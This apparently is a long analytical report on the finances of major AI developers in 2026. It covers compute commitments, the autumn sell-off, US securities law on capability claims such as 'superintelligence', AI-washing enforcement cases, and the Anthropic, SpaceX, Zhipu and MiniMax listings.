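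Anthropic's spending commitments go beyond the three cloud contracts. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) takes its figure from the first public filing in October, which also revealed that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centers. *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a November 10 amendment listed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, with some running as late as 2045. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. Anthropic's IPO raised $81.3 billion, which would cover that first year and leave about $10 billion. Much of the money from new shareholders could therefore soon become revenue for Anthropic's suppliers.

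Some suppliers are also lending Anthropic money or investing in it. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes notes that cover Anthropic's chip rent. The 9% interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. If the full $42 billion stayed unpaid for five years, Anthropic would owe almost $65 billion. This arrangement makes Anthropic's spending a weaker signal because Broadcom bears part of the risk.

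Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, Rijo reports. Google builds frontier models itself and is as well placed as anyone to judge how capable Anthropic's are, yet it negotiated a condition based on sales. Microsoft and OpenAI made a similar choice when they replaced "AGI" in their contract with a date and a payment cap.

A deal with a developer can raise a supplier's share price before any money changes hands. On October 6, 2025, the chipmaker Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) announced that OpenAI would buy enough of its chips to use six gigawatts of power, and AMD's shares rose about 24% that day. AMD also gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, roughly a tenth of the company, for one cent each. At the new price, those shares were worth nearly $33 billion. OpenAI could claim them only in stages, as it bought chips and AMD's share price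 reached targets of up to $600.

AMD's investors were therefore paying for sales to a customer that was still losing money, and the higher share price gave that customer more to spend on AMD's chips. This is a version of the flywheel that Foundation Capital described, and in this case a share price did jump. The jump doesn't show that the label "AGI" or "superintelligence" moved AMD's shares, because an order of that size from any customer would be good news for a chipmaker, and investors may have taken it as a sign that AMD's chips could compete with Nvidia's. But the order was credible only if OpenAI kept raising money, which depended on what its own investors believed about its future systems.

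### The sell-off of autumn 2026

Investors' worries about AI spending spread to the wider market in October. On October 22, the day after Meta's results, the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.6% to 26,008. It dropped another 5.5% on November 5, to 24,315, about 12% below its October record, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Chip shares did worse, with the PHLX index of chipmakers losing a quarter of its value over October and November, according to a December report by 24/7 Wall St. The Nasdaq had not recovered by December 4, when it closed at 24,187 after falling again, as Xinhua reported in *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026).

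Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributed the November 5 drop to investors' doubts that companies could keep financing their AI spending and that the spending would earn enough. It also cited investors' fears that the Democrats, who had just won the midterm elections, would slow data center construction.

Politics probably affected the timing of the sell-off more than its size. The closing figures imply that the Nasdaq was already about 7% below its record on November 4, so more than half of the 12% decline came before the worst day. Some of that earlier decline could have been political, since the election was on November 3 and investors may have foreseen the result. But Meta and Alphabet had been losing value since the summer, months before the election, because investors were worried about their cash flows.

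The financing explanation also fits the steep fall in chip shares. Chipmakers' revenue comes directly from other companies' capital spending, so it falls if those companies run short of cash or cannot get permission to build. Chip shares also had further to fall because they had risen the most, with the PHLX index doubling in the first half of the year.

Anthropic, one of the companies that depend most on future capability, completed a record IPO in the middle of the sell-off and then rose well above its offer price, which suggests that investors were not rejecting claims about superintelligence. OpenAI had to lower its target valuation, but that began before the worst of the sell-off and could reflect competition from Anthropic. The spread of "Super Intelligence" through company reports in October did not prevent the decline, and none of the reasons Reuters gave for the decline concerned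 the term. Labels could still have contributed earlier by helping to persuade investors to fund budgets that later worried them, but a fall in an index cannot show how much of the original rise was due to labels.

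## What the law lets a company claim when it sells shares

A company can be held liable for exaggerating its AI's capabilities when it sells shares. In the United States, this risk is fairly low in a private funding round and highest in an IPO. For forecasts, it falls again once the company is listed. But buyers can win a lawsuit only over a statement specific enough to be false or misleading, and talk of "superintelligence" is often too vague.

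### Private rounds

The main fraud rule is Rule 10b-5, which the SEC, the US stock market regulator, adopted in 1942. In connection with any sale of shares, it bans false statements of *material* facts, meaning facts that a reasonable investor would consider important, and statements that mislead by leaving such facts out. The rule covers a startup with ten employees as well as Microsoft. An investor who sues must show that the speaker lied or was reckless, that the investor relied on the statement, and that the falsehood caused a loss.

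A fund that bought shares in a private round and could have asked for test results will struggle to convince a judge that it relied on the word "superintelligence". It may also not want to sue, because other founders might then refuse its money. Regulators rarely see what founders tell investors in private meetings.

Founders can also protect their forecasts by attaching warnings. Under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, courts dismiss claims over a forecast that came with suitable warnings, unless the speaker meant to deceive. The law firm Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) notes that both private and listed companies can use this defense.

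### The quiet period

During the *quiet period* before an IPO, "gun-jumping" rules also limit what a company can say about the offering until its registration statement (the full S-1 filing) takes effect. The rules are meant to ensure that people decide whether to buy based on a document the company is liable for, rather than a magazine interview.

Publicity that stirs up interest in buying a company's shares can break the rules even if it doesn't mention them. In 2004 *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's IPO. Google responded by adding the interview to its prospectus, which made the company liable for what the founders had said. Buyers who receive an illegal offer can sue within a year for their money back with interest.

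A company can continue its ordinary product announcements before an IPO, so a chief executive who has called every new model a step toward superintelligence can fairly safely do so again at the next launch. Starting to say it in interviews a month before the IPO would be riskier. This gives developers a reason to start using a label routinely well before they list. It matters for OpenAI, whose chief executive has often discussed AGI on podcasts.

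The SEC wants to loosen these rules. Its chair, Paul Atkins, called them a "spider web" in a speech on May 26, 2026, according to Debevoise's *SEC Call to Modernize the IPO Process* (2026). Insurance Journal's *SEC Chairman Eyes ‘Gun-Jumping’ Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026) reports his argument that businesses communicate very differently now than when the SEC last overhauled the rules, more than 20 years ago. A week before the speech, according to Croke Fairchild's *Client Alert* (2026), the SEC had proposed wider exemptions for ordinary business communications around share sales. These were still proposals in late October, so Anthropic prepared its IPO under the existing rules.

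### Liability for the prospectus

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes exaggeration especially risky in an IPO. The section, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, lets buyers sue if the registration statement contained an untrue statement of a material fact or left out a fact needed to keep it from misleading. They don't have to prove that anyone lied, and they usually don't have to show that they relied on the statement or even read it.

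The company cannot defend itself by showing that it was careful. Its directors and the *underwriters*, the banks that sell the shares, can escape liability if they prove that they investigated reasonably and believed the document was accurate. They therefore have a strong personal reason to ask for evidence before a claim goes in, and to remove any claim that has none.

Damages depend on the offering price:

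damages per share = the lower of the price paid and the offering price − value when the buyer sues

Suppose a developer sells shares at $80. Someone buys one on the exchange for $100 and sues when it is worth $50. The damages are $30, because the calculation starts from the developer's selling price of $80. If the buyer sold the share before suing, the sale price replaces the $50. If the company proves that a general sell-off caused $20 of the $30 loss, the buyer gets $10. In an IPO the size of Anthropic's, total damages could theoretically reach the full $81.3 billion.

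Buyers must also show that their shares came from the offering covered by the registration statement. This is easy at first, when those may be the only shares on the market. Once employees and early investors start selling theirs, new buyers often cannot tell whether the shares they bought came from the offering. In March 2026 an appeals court rejected a Section 11 claim against Barclays for a similar reason (Cornerstone Research, *Securities Class Action Filings*, 2026). The strictest liability therefore mainly protects people who buy in the IPO or soon after it.

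### Forecasts

In 1995, Congress gave listed companies special protection from private lawsuits over their forecasts, though the SEC can still sue. Under the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, a company can defeat such a lawsuit if it identified the statement as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without warnings, it wins unless the investor proves that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false or misleading. The protection covers plans for products, so Mark Zuckerberg can tell Meta's investors about future personal superintelligence with little fear of a shareholder suit.

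The statute's safe harbor excludes forecasts made in connection with an IPO. Amanda Rose, a law professor, writes in *SPAC Mergers, IPOs, and the PSLRA's Safe Harbor* that companies going public do not publish projections because the liability risk is too great. Companies that listed by merging with a *SPAC*, a listed shell company set up to buy a private one, routinely published them because the exclusion did not cover mergers. In 2024, the SEC removed the protection from SPAC deals too.

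| Stage | What a buyer must prove about the speaker | Protection for forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Private round | A lie or recklessness | Warnings, under "bespeaks caution" |
| IPO prospectus | Nothing, when suing the company under Section 11 | Warnings, under "bespeaks caution" |
| Listed company | A lie or recklessness, or actual knowledge for forecasts | The 1995 statute, as well as "bespeaks caution" |

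The exclusion gives AI developers more reason to avoid forecasts in the prospectus than in any other document, even though most of their value depends on the future. Investors have to get forecasts from analysts, executives' essays and old podcasts, or infer them from a label such as "superintelligence".

The SEC could extend the protection to IPOs by rule. Its 2026 agenda lists 38 possible rules, but none of those described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Gottlieb Discusses SEC's 2026 Rulemaking Agenda* (2026) would do so. Another proposal, described in KMK Law's *Securities Snapshot* (2026), would let companies use a short form to sell more shares immediately after going public, instead of waiting a year. Because this second sale would not be an IPO, a developer could leave its forecasts out of the first sale and use them to promote the second.

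### Puffery and three sentences about a model

Courts also dismiss claims over *puffery*, praise so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it, such as calling a product "world-class". The jump in the shares of Allbirds and other renamed companies casts doubt on the doctrine's assumption that investors ignore such language, and a shareholder's lawyer could cite it as evidence that a label was material. But the law protects *reasonable* investors, and a judge may not think it reasonable to pay seven times as much for shares in a sneaker company because it changed its name.

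A developer that says "We are building superintelligence" is describing a goal. The statement is true if the company is really trying, even if its chances are poor and it later fails. A buyer of its shares might have a case if internal documents showed that the company had moved nearly all its researchers and chips to an advertising product.

"Our model is superintelligent" is riskier because it describes the present, so the protection for forecasts doesn't apply. The developer would probably argue that the statement was puffery or an opinion. In *Omnicare*, a 2015 case about a registration statement, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. The opinion can still mislead if the speaker leaves out facts that undercut it. For example, investors might have a good claim if the developer didn't disclose that its own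 tests had shown the model failing at routine office work.

Plaintiffs would still have to persuade a court that "superintelligent" has a definite meaning. A model that could not manage routine office work would probably not meet Nick Bostrom's definition. A court would not have to accept the much looser federal definition of "Super Intelligence", but the defense could use it to argue that the word has no agreed threshold.

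"Our model scores 90% on test X" is the easiest of the three to challenge. If the company's records show 70%, and the score mattered to investors, a buyer in the IPO needs to prove little else. Even a true score can mislead, for instance if the company does not mention that the model had trained on the answers. Statements about numbers can also lead to liability outside AI. Cornerstone Research reports that in March 2026 a jury found Elon Musk liable for false or misleading statements about the number of bots and fake accounts on Twitter.

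Vague labels are therefore legally safer for developers than measurable claims, but investors can learn much more from a test score, partly because of the legal risk it carries. A weak developer could lose billions of dollars by publishing a false score in a prospectus, whereas a strong developer risks very little by publishing a true one, so the score meets Michael Spence's condition for a credible signal. Investors learn little from "superintelligence", even in a prospectus, because weak and strong developers can use the word at about the same risk.

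### What regulators have punished

The SEC's first AI-washing cases, in March 2024, were against two small investment advisers. Delphia had advertised for about four years that it used AI to analyze clients' data and choose investments, and Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, said the firms had not been using AI in the ways they advertised (Carrier Management, 2024). The firms paid a total of $400,000 without admitting or denying the charges, according to Reuters' *US SEC fines two investment advisers over AI claims* (2024). Delphia paid $225,000 of that, according to PLANADVISER's *2 Advisers Fined for 'AI Washing' Marketing Violations*. Both firms were trying to attract clients, so the cases are weak evidence of how the SEC would treat claims that raise a company's own share price.

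In January 2025, Presto Automation became the first listed company to face an SEC case of this kind. It sold restaurants a voice system that took customers' orders. According to State of AI, an online guide, Presto had not disclosed that another company owned the technology, and people had to step in far more often than Presto had suggested to investors. The SEC imposed no fine.

Private companies can get into worse trouble, as the case of the shopping app Nate shows. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million after telling investors that the app used AI to complete purchases on any shopping site. Federal prosecutors alleged in April 2025 that the app's automation rate was effectively zero and that workers in the Philippines were making the purchases by hand. They charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud, each of which carries up to 20 years in prison. The SEC also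 sued him.

*AI-Washing Liability* (Sneider, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has brought at least 12 cases over deceptive AI marketing since 2024. In one case, Workado advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC said it was only 53% accurate on general text. Workado's claim was easy to disprove because it was so precise.

Another FTC case suggests that a label can also be risky if it refers to a particular job. DoNotPay advertised its chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. Advertisers must have evidence before making factual claims, and the word "lawyer" gave the FTC a standard to compare the product with. "Superintelligence" doesn't refer to a job, but a company that advertised a "superintelligent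 lawyer" could face a similar complaint.

| Company | What it claimed | What the authorities said was true | Money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | AI used clients' data to choose investments | It did not have that AI | $225,000 fine | SEC settlement, 2024 |
| Global Predictions | "First regulated AI financial advisor" | It could not support the claim | $175,000 fine | SEC settlement, 2024 |
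| DoNotPay | A "robot lawyer" | It had not tested the chatbot against lawyers | $193,000 payment | FTC settlement, 2024 |
| Presto | Its voice AI took restaurant orders | Another company owned the technology, and people often stepped in | No fine | SEC settlement, 2025 |
| Nate | AI completed purchases | Workers completed them by hand | Over $40 million raised | Criminal charges and SEC suit, 2025 |
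| Workado | A detector that was 98% accurate | 53% accurate on general text | No fine | FTC settlement, 2025 |

These six cases concerned AI that did not exist, did not work as described or had no evidence behind it. None depended on a claim about AGI or superintelligence. Anthropic and OpenAI have AI that works, so a regulator challenging their labels would have to argue about how capable that AI is. That is much harder than showing that workers in the Philippines were doing what a company said its AI did.

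The SEC set up a unit in February 2025 that treats AI washing as a priority, according to State of AI. But Sneider found in March 2026 that private lawsuits were growing faster than enforcement.

### Shareholder suits

Cornerstone Research tracks securities class actions, in which one or more investors sue on behalf of many. It counted seven related to AI in 2023, 15 in 2024, 16 in 2025 and another 15 in the first half of 2026. The total since 2020 is 72.

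| Year | AI-related class actions |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 5 |
| 2021 | 8 |
| 2022 | 6 |
| 2023 | 7 |
| 2024 | 15 |
| 2025 | 16 |
| 2026 (first half) | 15 |

Cornerstone says the 2026 figure is on pace to nearly double the 2025 total, but half-year counts are a poor guide to full-year totals. Investors filed 12 such suits in the first half of 2025 and only four in the second, according to Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings 2025 Year in Review*. Doubling the first-half count would have predicted 24 suits for the year, but the actual total was 16.

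"AI-related" is also a broader category than AI washing, and six of the 15 suits in early 2026 concerned only data centers or hardware. All 15 included fraud claims under the law behind Rule 10b-5, and only one also included a Section 11 claim. The small number of Section 11 claims is unsurprising because SpaceX did not list until June and Anthropic did not list until November. Buyers in those IPOs could use Section 11 if they found a false statement in the prospectus.

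The companies sued in early 2026 lost a combined $385 billion in market value when the news behind the suits came out, 73% of the total for all securities class actions. The $385 billion includes losses unrelated to the alleged falsehoods, and Cornerstone warns against treating it as an estimate of damages.

Much less is known about how the AI suits end. Few class actions of any kind reach a jury. Sneider gives a median settlement of $11.5 million, but few of the AI suits can have settled, because most are so recent. The figure must therefore come from a small number of older cases or from a wider group of suits. Cooley's *Securities Class Action Trends* (2026) reports that settlements across securities suits as a whole became more numerous and larger in the first half of 2026.

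The threat of a lawsuit does little to deter developers, mainly because a suit over the label alone would probably fail. If $11.5 million is a typical settlement, it would also hardly deter a developer the size of Anthropic, which would raise nearly $4 billion more if the label increased its IPO price by 5%. But settlements tend to grow with investors' losses, so a sharp fall in a trillion-dollar company's shares could lead to a far larger one.

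### The FTC's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It had opened the inquiry that summer, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which summarizes reports by CBS News and ABC News. The FTC is looking into possible "unfair or deceptive" acts and harm to consumers. Neither report specified the conduct under investigation.

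The FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic over recent safety incidents, as Curi reported in *Scoop* (2026), and planned to request information from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Exaggerated claims about capability could count as deceptive, but there is no sign so far that the FTC is investigating them. If it does accuse either company of deception, the company's statements about how safe its models are seem a more likely target than its statements about how intelligent they are.

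## The 2026 listings: what was claimed and what investors paid

The largest AI listings of 2026 relied more on estimates of market size than on words such as "AGI". A *total addressable market* (TAM) is the annual revenue a company would collect if it won every sale it could conceivably compete for. SpaceX, which listed in June, put its TAM at $28.5 trillion. Anthropic, which listed in November, was preparing to tell investors that its TAM was more than $30 trillion, according to a Wall Street Journal report discussed in *Anthropic's $30 trillion market size estimate* (Nolan, 2026). The annual output of the United States is also roughly $30 trillion.

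### Market size as a claim about capability

SpaceX could claim such a large market only because it had bought xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February. By April, it saw a bigger opportunity in AI for businesses than in space, according to Reuters' *SpaceX conquered the stars, now eyes bigger opportunity in AI* (2026). Its rockets, satellite internet and mobile service made up only about $2 trillion of the claimed market. AI made up the other $26.5 trillion, or 93% of the total, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026). Oman Observer's *SpaceX conquered the stars, now eyes bigger opportunity in AI* puts AI for businesses alone at $22.7 trillion. At its second-quarter rate, SpaceX's AI division was bringing in about $1 of revenue a year for every $2,600 of the AI market it claimed.

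The newsletter Cape Fear Advisors calculates in *SpaceX's $28,500,000,000,000 TAM* that the full market SpaceX claimed was about 1,500 times its annual revenue, which implies revenue of about $19 billion. Its main objection is that even a modest share of that market would require several times as much investment as the IPO and SpaceX's disclosed commitments could fund together. This is a better criticism than calling the number absurd, because it identifies what would stop SpaceX from reaching it.

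Anthropic's bankers reportedly estimated the size of its market from all the work that AI models could do, rather than from what companies spend on software. Alex Brunicki of the venture firm Backed VC told Nolan that the market for a product that replaces human work from end to end is essentially the labor market for that work. World output is about $120 trillion a year and workers earn roughly half of it, so a $30 trillion market would equal about half of all pay worldwide. Anthropic's chief executive dislikes the term "AGI", but a market that large would require something close to AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it.

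Wages are also higher than what AI developers could charge once they compete on price. If developers charged a tenth of the wage, $30 trillion of work would bring them $3 trillion combined. Brunicki said that cheaper models built on open-source systems could take much of the market from Anthropic.

Dina (2026), in *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more*, compares the figure with actual sales. The 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of US shares, had combined revenue of $2.4 trillion last year. Uber claimed a $6 trillion market in 2019 by counting the value of every mile traveled by car and public transport, and analysts thought even that was aggressive.

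A huge TAM can persuade investors because it makes a demanding forecast look modest. Suppose Anthropic is worth $1.49 trillion and its investors want a return of 15% a year for ten years. The company would have to be worth about $6 trillion at the end of that period. If investors then pay 25 times annual profits, and profits are 30% of revenue, it would need about $800 billion of revenue a year. That is a third of what all 191 of those technology companies sell today, but less than 3% of a $30 trillion market.

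Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, dismissed the figure in *Anthropic's $30 trillion fantasy* (Marcus, 2026) and warned that small investors and pension funds would probably bear the losses. He noted that Thomson Reuters, a Claude customer, had built its own model on Alibaba's open Qwen to rely less on Anthropic. He predicted a "trainwreck" unless Anthropic scaled back expectations for its IPO. The IPO went well, but expectations had come down first, so his prediction was not really tested. Marcus is right that $30 trillion is useless as a forecast of Anthropic's sales, though a TAM is not meant to be one.

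Brunicki expected professional investors to treat the number as a mission statement and build their own forecasts from contracts and products, while smaller investors might take it at face value. SpaceX's experience suggests that the effect of such a number doesn't last. Dina notes that the company's record TAM had not held up its share price by late August.

### What the prospectuses promised

SpaceX told investors that it wanted to make life multiplanetary and understand the "true nature of the universe", according to Fortune's *SpaceX IPO targets $28.5 trillion total addressable market* (2026). This mission is more ambitious than building superintelligence and even harder to price. Musk did not promise to rename the AI division SpaceXSI until four months after the June listing, so the new name cannot have affected what buyers paid.

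The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) uses the mild phrase "advanced AI", but the filing makes bolder claims further in. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that Anthropic's AI would increasingly build its successors, and notes the company's warning that it will otherwise lose to rivals. An amendment on November 2 went further, disclosing that Anthropic might "imminently" reach its own safety policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

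That sentence is more informative to an investor than the word "superintelligence" because it refers to a written definition, gives a rough date, and appears in a document for which Anthropic is liable. Outside evidence also supported it. *AI's great divergence* (Basu, 2026) reports that researchers from the nonprofit METR, working inside Anthropic, found that models were advancing at nearly twice their historical pace, probably because of AI itself. By Anthropic's own count, Claude led fewer than 1% of the company's AI research tasks in February and more than a quarter by August, with people still supervising.

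Other parts of the prospectus were plainly not written to excite buyers. It advised them not to think of their purchase "in purely transactional terms", as the Financial Times reported, and gave the founders 50.1% of the ordinary vote.

### Growth, and a loss that came from success

Anthropic's accounts showed quarterly revenue growing from $197 million in early 2025 to about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate few companies have matched.

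| Quarter | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.38 billion | – |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.73 billion | $1.67 billion loss |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.56 billion | $0.97 billion profit |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $0.57 billion loss |

These figures come from Rijo's account of the filings. Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice and $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Renting at short notice costs much more than booking capacity years ahead. Anthropic's *net revenue retention* was about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier.

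The net loss looks far worse, at $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 alone (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Mowshowitz explains that nearly all of this came from the rising value of Anthropic's own shares. The company had issued notes that investors could convert into shares. If a company borrows $10 billion with notes that convert into a billion shares worth $10 each, and the shares then rise to $30, the notes are worth $30 billion and the company has to record a $20 billion loss, although no cash has left it. Anthropic's cash flow in those six months was positive, at $3.9 billion. The net loss is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic's business loses money, since the company's higher valuation made the loss larger.

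Investors had a better reason to worry about the slowdown. Revenue grew 144% from the first quarter to the second, and then 47% in the third. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) estimated the returns for someone buying at the $2 trillion valuation then under discussion. If the third quarter's slowdown continued, revenue in the next year would be about $82 billion, and the buyer would earn 2.2% to 4.5% a year over the following decade, even if Anthropic then grew as fast as Alphabet did in its best ten years. A US government bond paid about 5%. If revenue instead grew at the low end of the rates in the filing, it would reach $193 billion, and the buyer would earn 11.4% to 13.9% a year. At the actual IPO valuation, each return would be about three percentage points higher.

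The gap between those two outcomes depends on one year's sales, so reasonable prices for a company like this would range very widely even without a capability label.

### Reconciling the valuations

Within a few weeks, press reports valued Anthropic at anywhere from $1 trillion to $2 trillion. Most of these valuations were correct for a particular time and share count.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) takes its share counts from the November 10 amendment. About 13.09 billion shares would exist after the offering, or 15.93 billion including those promised to employees and others. The Financial Times valuation of $1.49 trillion at the $83 IPO price, relayed by Dina (2026) in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*, implies about 17.95 billion shares, about two billion more than the amendment's larger total. The offering's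 growth after November 10 and Anthropic's private share sales to business partners together explain less than a quarter of that difference.

| Moment | Share price | 13.09 billion shares | 15.93 billion shares | 17.95 billion shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the price range | $70 | $0.92 trillion | $1.12 trillion | $1.26 trillion |
| Top of the price range | $78 | $1.02 trillion | $1.24 trillion | $1.40 trillion |
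| IPO price | $83 | $1.09 trillion | $1.32 trillion | $1.49 trillion |
| First trade, November 19 | $111.50 | $1.46 trillion | $1.78 trillion | $2.00 trillion |
| Close, November 19 | $97.17 | $1.27 trillion | $1.55 trillion | $1.74 trillion |

Newspapers reported first-day closing valuations of $1.3 trillion and $1.75 trillion, the lowest and highest figures in the last row. Anthropic was worth $2 trillion only briefly, at the opening price and using the largest share count.

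The reported amount raised varies for a similar reason. Anthropic and its co-founders sold 980 million shares at $83, for $81.3 billion. The banks had an option to sell more, and another 15% would bring the total to $93.5 billion. The total in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026) also includes the $26 billion private sale to partners. The same kind of option raised SpaceX's total from $75 billion to $86.2 billion.

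Anthropic's IPO raised more money than SpaceX's, but SpaceX listed at a higher valuation, $1.77 trillion. Later valuations of SpaceX are hard to compare. Lange put it at $1.34 trillion in early October, and ABC News put it at $1.95 trillion in mid-November. SpaceX is unlikely to have gained 46% in six weeks while markets were falling, so the two figures probably use different share counts as well as different share prices.

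### What a first-day rise measures

Anthropic's shares opened 34% above the IPO price on November 19 and closed 17% above it, on a day when the Nasdaq fell 2.3%. Subtracting the market's fall gives an abnormal return of about 19%. (A proper event study is impossible here, because the shares had no earlier trading days from which to estimate their usual behavior.)

The 19% first-day return compares the price the company and its banks chose with the price buyers set on the exchange the next day. Neither price is the company's true value, so the return does not measure hype. Suppose a company is worth $70 a share, but a sales campaign persuades everyone that it is worth $90. The banks will price the IPO at about $90, so the first-day return will be close to zero even though the price includes about $20 of hype.

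First-day gains are also normal. US IPOs since 1980 have risen a little under 20% on average on their first day, according to Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida who keeps the standard statistics. One explanation is the *winner's curse*. Suppose two companies each sell shares at $80, but one is worth $100 a share and the other $60. Investors who have done their research order only the good one. An investor who can't tell them apart orders 100 shares of each and receives all 100 of the bad one but only 20 of the good one, because demand for it is so high. The investor gains $400 on the good shares and loses $2,000 on the bad ones. Such investors will stay away unless the banks cut both prices to about $67. The good company then rises 50% on its first day and the bad one falls 10%, so the average gain is 20% even without hype.

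Anthropic seems to have raised less than it could have in this way. Selling its 980 million shares at the first day's closing price would have raised nearly $14 billion more. Investors had ordered close to seven times the shares on offer, Dina reports, so the company knew it could probably charge more than $83 a share.

Hype can still affect the price on the first day, because few people can sell. The 980 million shares were about 7.5% of the total, and employees and early investors normally have to wait months before selling theirs. Someone who thinks the price is too high but owns no shares can do little to push it down until there are shares to borrow, so optimists have more influence than they will later. Small investors bought about $772 million of Anthropic's shares that day, the most for any debut in Vanda Research's records, according to The News International's *Anthropic stock drops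 after IPO as AI trade faces reality check* (2026). That shows public excitement, but it was less than 1% of what the IPO raised.

### The weeks afterward

On the second day the shares fell as low as $85.12 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Slide 12% as AI Stock Rout Spreads Across Global Markets*, 2026). The strong debut had not revived enthusiasm for other AI companies, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). The following Monday, AI infrastructure shares surged while Anthropic's fell. *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles* (Moadel, 2026) links this partly to Anthropic's governance and to the additional shares due to come onto the market. On Tuesday, November 24, the price dropped below $83, so anyone who had bought at the opening price had lost more than a quarter of their money in under a week.

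Fading first-day enthusiasm would explain this, but so would bad news. *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target* (Moadel, 2026) suggests that a prominent analyst's warning and a rival backed by Nvidia were putting buyers off. Meanwhile, the broker Canaccord's $135 target implied a valuation of about $2.4 trillion on the fullest share count.

Reports of Anthropic's share price in early December conflict. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026) gives a close of $91.88 on Friday, December 4, after a gain of 10.98%, so the shares must have closed near $83 on Thursday. TMTPost's figures imply a Thursday close near $121, which is consistent with ABC Bourse's valuation of nearly $2.2 trillion. To reach $121, the shares would have had to rise by more than 45% in nine days, which would be extraordinary, though two sources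 support it. At $91.88, Anthropic would be worth about $1.65 trillion on the fullest count of its shares. Someone who had bought at the first day's close would be down 5% at that price, but up 18% at $114.44, TMTPost's last price for Friday morning. In both accounts the shares were above the IPO price on December 4.

### Zhipu and MiniMax

Two Chinese developers went public in Hong Kong well before SpaceX's listing, Zhipu on January 8, 2026, and MiniMax a day later. Their offerings were far smaller, raising about $560 million and $620 million respectively at valuations of about $6.5 billion each. Both companies had annual revenue in the tens of millions of dollars and losses many times larger, so investors were paying almost entirely for expected future earnings.

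Zhipu and MiniMax both presented themselves as AGI companies. Zhipu was promoted as the first listed company whose core business was foundation models for AGI, and MiniMax described AGI as its goal. Yet Zhipu's shares rose 13% on their first day of trading, while MiniMax's rose 109%.

Comparing Zhipu with MiniMax is almost the reverse of studying renamed companies, since the two shared a label but had different results. Zhipu sold mostly to Chinese companies and public bodies, while MiniMax earned most of its revenue abroad, largely from consumer apps. The shared label may have helped both companies list with so little revenue, but it can't explain why one stock rose eight times as much as the other.

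### What set the dates

The three big American developers moved toward the stock market at about the same time. SpaceX published its prospectus on May 20. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on June 1, and OpenAI had also filed confidentially by that month, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*. A confidential filing lets the SEC review a company's documents before the public sees them, and does not commit the company to selling shares. Anthropic said its filing gave it "the option to go public", depending on market conditions.

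The need for cash does not explain the order of the listings well. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, and owed $70.7 billion on computing and other commitments over the next year. Days before its draft filing, it had raised $65 billion privately at a valuation of $965 billion. It will eventually need far more money, because its total commitments are around $900 billion, but it could have waited another year to list. OpenAI, which Fortune (2026) called the less profitable of the two, chose to wait even though it had more trouble raising money privately.

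Rivalry fits the June filings better. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) presents Anthropic's filing as a chance to get ahead of OpenAI, whose valuation it had just passed. OpenAI's latest valuation was then $852 billion, according to Michigan Public's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* (2026). Fortune reported speculation that whichever company listed first could reduce demand for the other's shares. Axios doubted in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) that this mattered much, since most large funds would own all of the big AI companies. OpenAI's later behavior supports Axios, because the company would have tried harder to avoid going second if that were very damaging.

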